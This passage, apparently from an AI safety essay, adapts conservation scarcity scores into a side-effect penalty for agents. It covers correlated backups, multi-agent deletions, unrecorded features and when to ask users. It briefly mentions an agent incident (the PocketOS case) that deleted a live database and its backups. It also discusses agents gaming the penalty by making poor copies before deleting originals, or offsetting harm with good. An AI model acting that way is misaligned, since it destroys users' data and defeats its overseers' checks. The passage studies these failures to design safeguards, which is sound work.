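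The agent shouldn't control the grouping. Lindner and colleagues warn that an advanced system may predict more accurately, and so do better, if it can change how it describes the world. But its designer would then lose control over how detailed the description is. The designer could let the agent predict with whatever description works best, then convert the predictions into a fixed list of kinds before calculating the penalty.

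### Things that are irreplaceable and harmful

Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting other files unnecessarily. If a scarcity-weighted measure gave every kind of thing a positive value, it would protect the virus more as the agent removed it, and would protect the last copy most. The last stock of a dangerous pathogen raises the same problem, because the fact that nobody could replace it may be a good reason to destroy it.

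The formula can allow for this if the designer gives the kind a negative value. Suppose the pathogen has a value of −100. Destroying the last vial raises the total from −50 to 0, so there is no penalty. Producing the first vial would incur a penalty of 50. A different curve might suit harmful things better, since the tenth vial could be as likely to escape as the first.

A negative value works only if people agree that the thing is harmful. A vaccine researcher may want to keep the last sample while a neighbour of the laboratory wants it destroyed. If half the people consulted value it at 100 and half at −100, the average is zero, and the agent is free to disturb something that everybody thinks is extremely important. The designer should therefore record disagreement about the sign separately and have the agent leave such things alone until someone with authority decides.

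Because the pathogen is scarce, a decision to destroy it can't be corrected later, which is a reason to take more time over the decision. Its scarcity isn't evidence of whether it is good or bad.

### Copies that fail together

The formula $1 - p^n$ assumes that each copy survives or fails independently. Suppose a company has three copies of a database, each with a 10 per cent chance of being lost. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. If the copies are on one disk and the only danger is that the disk will fail, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with a single copy.

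Gumbs and colleagues also multiply the extinction risks of related species, which treats those risks as independent. This could underestimate the chance of losing all the species if they live in the same valley and a single disease could kill them all.

The designer can respond by counting independent places instead of copies. Three copies on one disk and a fourth in another building would count as two. Deleting one of the three on the disk would carry no penalty, while deleting the one in the other building would carry a penalty of a quarter of the database's value. Under a plain count of four, the penalty for either deletion would have been a sixteenth.

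An agent may not know which copies are independent. In the PocketOS case, a single request deleted the live database and made its backups appear unavailable. A cautious agent could count copies as a single copy unless it has evidence that they are separate. It could do the same for everything it can delete with the same password, since one mistake of its own could delete it all. This would make it too careful with some well-protected files, but it could avoid much of the excess caution by checking where the copies are.

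### Manufactured substitutes

An agent could also lower its penalty for destroying something by first making more examples of it. If it makes nine copies of a file and then deletes the original, the count is nine against a baseline of one, so there is no penalty. People move files between disks this way, and it is fine if the copies are perfect and in a safe place, but not if the agent has replaced a family video with nine blurred versions to save space.

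Both fields face related problems when a loss is offset by a gain. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and destroys the vase that was there. A measure based only on how much control the agent had over its environment might not change. *Be Considerate* acknowledges that one version of its method could lead an agent to cause harm and do just enough good to offset it. Bacaro and Fonda (2026), in *Toward the Full Operationalization of the Dark Diversity Concept*, cite recent reviews finding that biodiversity offsets often fail to achieve "no net loss". The English rules that stop developers from replacing chalk grassland with a more common type exist for a similar reason.

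Setting gains to zero prevents the agent from offsetting the loss of one kind of thing with a gain in another, but it doesn't prevent the agent from replacing something with a poor substitute of the same kind. The designer could refuse to count anything the agent has made as a substitute, but the agent would be penalized half a file's value every time it moved the only copy to a new disk. It would be better to count a substitute only after an independent check. For a file, a program can confirm that the new copy is identical and that it opens. For a video in a new format, the owner may have to look at it.

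Living substitutes take longer to check. Eyres and colleagues designed their score so that a loss in one place and an equal gain elsewhere cancel out, but they say that offsets based on restoring habitat need extra safeguards because recovery is slow and uncertain. A robot that cuts down an old tree and plants ten seedlings should be penalized for the loss of the tree now, even if it later gets credit for the seedlings that survive.

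### When many agents each take one

Suppose ten agents each need disk space and find the same file in ten places. Each agent sees ten copies and calculates that the penalty for deleting one is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, of the file's value. If all ten delete a different copy at the same time, their penalties total only about 0.01 of that value, even though they have destroyed a file whose value was almost entirely secure.

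A shared record of the copies would correct the total penalty. If the agents act one at a time and each sees the current number of copies, their penalties are 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 0.5, which add up to 0.999. The simulated market for irreplaceability worked similarly, recalculating every site's score after each trade. The agents would also need to reserve a copy before deleting it, so that two of them could not act on the same count.

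The last agent then receives half the total penalty, although it deleted no more than the first. This helps prevent the loss because the last agent has the strongest reason to stop. It would be an unfair way to decide who should pay for a replacement, and the company could divide that bill equally instead.

Agents that belong to different owners may not share a record. The philosopher Nye considers a similar problem in environmental ethics, where one person's emissions can seem too small to make a difference, and argues for judging such acts by their expected consequences. An agent could do this by estimating what the others will do. If each of the other nine copies has an even chance of being deleted by its agent, and any copy that remains still has an even chance of being lost later, the expected cost of deleting the tenth is

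$$0.5 \times 0.75^9 \approx 0.04$$

of the file's value. This is about 38 times the figure the agent would get by assuming that everyone else leaves their copies alone.

The estimate assumes that the other agents decide independently. If all ten agents run on the same model with the same instructions, they will probably make the same choice. Each should then consider the effect of losing every copy of the file, which would destroy nearly all of its value.

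### Features nobody recorded

A feature that isn't on the list has no weight. Environmental impact assessments have the same weakness. Bacaro and Fonda argue that these assessments mostly evaluate what surveyors happen to observe during a baseline survey, often a single short visit. For mining projects in Minas Gerais, Brazil, surveyors recorded an average of 11.6 mammal species, while 37 could have been present in the wider region. Not all 37 would live at every site, but a substantial part of the gap was consistent with surveyors missing animals that were there.

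The error is especially serious for a measure that relies on scarcity, because rare species are among the easiest to miss. The features that should have the largest weights are therefore the most likely to have none. The large dataset behind the score by Eyres and colleagues also excludes species with missing data and those that live in caves or underground, so the score would not penalize a quarry for destroying the only home of a blind cave salamander.

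An agent that overlooks a second copy of a file will treat the first as irreplaceable and be too careful with it. If it counts a backup that no longer works, it will be too careless. If it overlooks the file altogether, the measure gives it no reason to be careful. It is therefore more urgent for the agent to check that supposed backups work and to look for unlisted files than to look for extra copies of files it already knows about.

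Bacaro and Fonda want assessors to compare the species they find with those they would expect to find. They distinguish species that are present but undetected from "dark diversity", meaning species that could live at a site and occur in the surrounding region but are currently absent. In one set of Himalayan alpine grasslands, undisturbed sites had 23 observed species and an estimated 22 suitable but absent ones, while disturbed sites had 12 observed and an estimated 23 absent. A survey of the disturbed sites alone would not show how many species might return.

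Before wiping a company's server, an agent could similarly compare what it has found there with what most companies have, such as payroll records, contracts and customer accounts. If it has found no payroll records, the company may store them elsewhere, or the agent may have missed them. It should find out which before it continues. A language model could list what to expect, although it would do worst with whatever is unusual about the company.

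Good weights also don't help if the agent can't foresee what it will damage. Schimpf and Fluri argue that even an AI with perfect knowledge of human values might cause catastrophic side effects, because it can observe only part of the world and its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks.

### Default weights and questions

Some features are visible but unfamiliar, such as a file in a format the agent doesn't recognise. Giving them no weight would be reckless. Gumbs and colleagues faced a similar problem with species whose extinction risk nobody has assessed. They make at least 100 random draws from the range of risks for all species and see how the score varies, rather than assuming the unassessed species are safe.

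A designer could set the default value of an unfamiliar file to the average value of the files people have already rated. If 90 of every 100 rated files have a value of 1 and the other ten have a value of 100, the average is 10.9. An unfamiliar file would then count about eleven times as much as a typical one, because it might be one of the valuable ones. The agent should also assume that an unfamiliar file is the only copy until it finds another.

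High defaults could stop an agent from clearing out thousands of worthless temporary files. It can often solve this by opening a few and finding out which program made them. The agent has a reason to look because once it knows a file is worthless, deleting it adds little to the penalty. The defaults will be wrong if unfamiliar files differ from those people have rated, so designers would need to check the defaults against real losses.

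Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that the threat scores in the original formula were arbitrary and that "something had to be agreed in order to proceed". They settled the new version at a workshop where every decision needed general agreement, and kept its parts separate so that others could replace one without reopening the rest. A scarcity-weighted measure could follow that example, so that a company could improve its estimate of how often backups fail without renegotiating the value of its database.

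No default can protect something the agent hasn't detected, so designers would need other safeguards for undetected things, such as limiting what the agent can reach or adding the same small penalty for every change.

Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of just subtracting it from the reward. An agent can also calculate when it is worth asking the user. Suppose that deleting a folder would earn the agent 3 points, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the folder contains the only copy of something, in which case deleting it would bring a penalty of 50 points. The expected penalty is $0.02 \times 50 = 1$ point, so deleting the folder without asking is worth 2 points on average. If the agent asks and the user knows the answer, it deletes the folder only when that is safe, which is 98 per cent of the time, and earns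 2.94 points on average. The agent should therefore ask if the interruption reduces its reward by less than 0.94 points, even though deleting the folder without asking was already worthwhile on average.

The scarcity-weighted agent would ask questions in cases where some existing methods ask none. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a survey of the field, describes an agent that asks which features it may change only if it can't find a plan that leaves them alone. That agent is safer with features it knows it is unsure about, because it never changes them without permission. The scarcity-weighted agent would risk doing so if the penalty for interrupting someone exceeded 0.94 points, so a designer might still want a rule that certain actions always require permission.

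*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a rule of this type. It sorts an agent's actions into five classes by how easily someone can recover from them, and by default its software asks before any action in the three classes that are hardest to recover from. The paper doesn't use reversibility as a substitute for severity, because even an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime. The two approaches could be combined by using an action's class to decide whether the agent has to ask, and the scarcity-weighted penalty to decide which items it lists first in the request.

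Suppose a server is overheating, nobody can answer the agent before it fails, and the agent can save only one of two databases. The agent should save the one with no copy elsewhere, unless the other is worth more than twice as much even with an independent backup.
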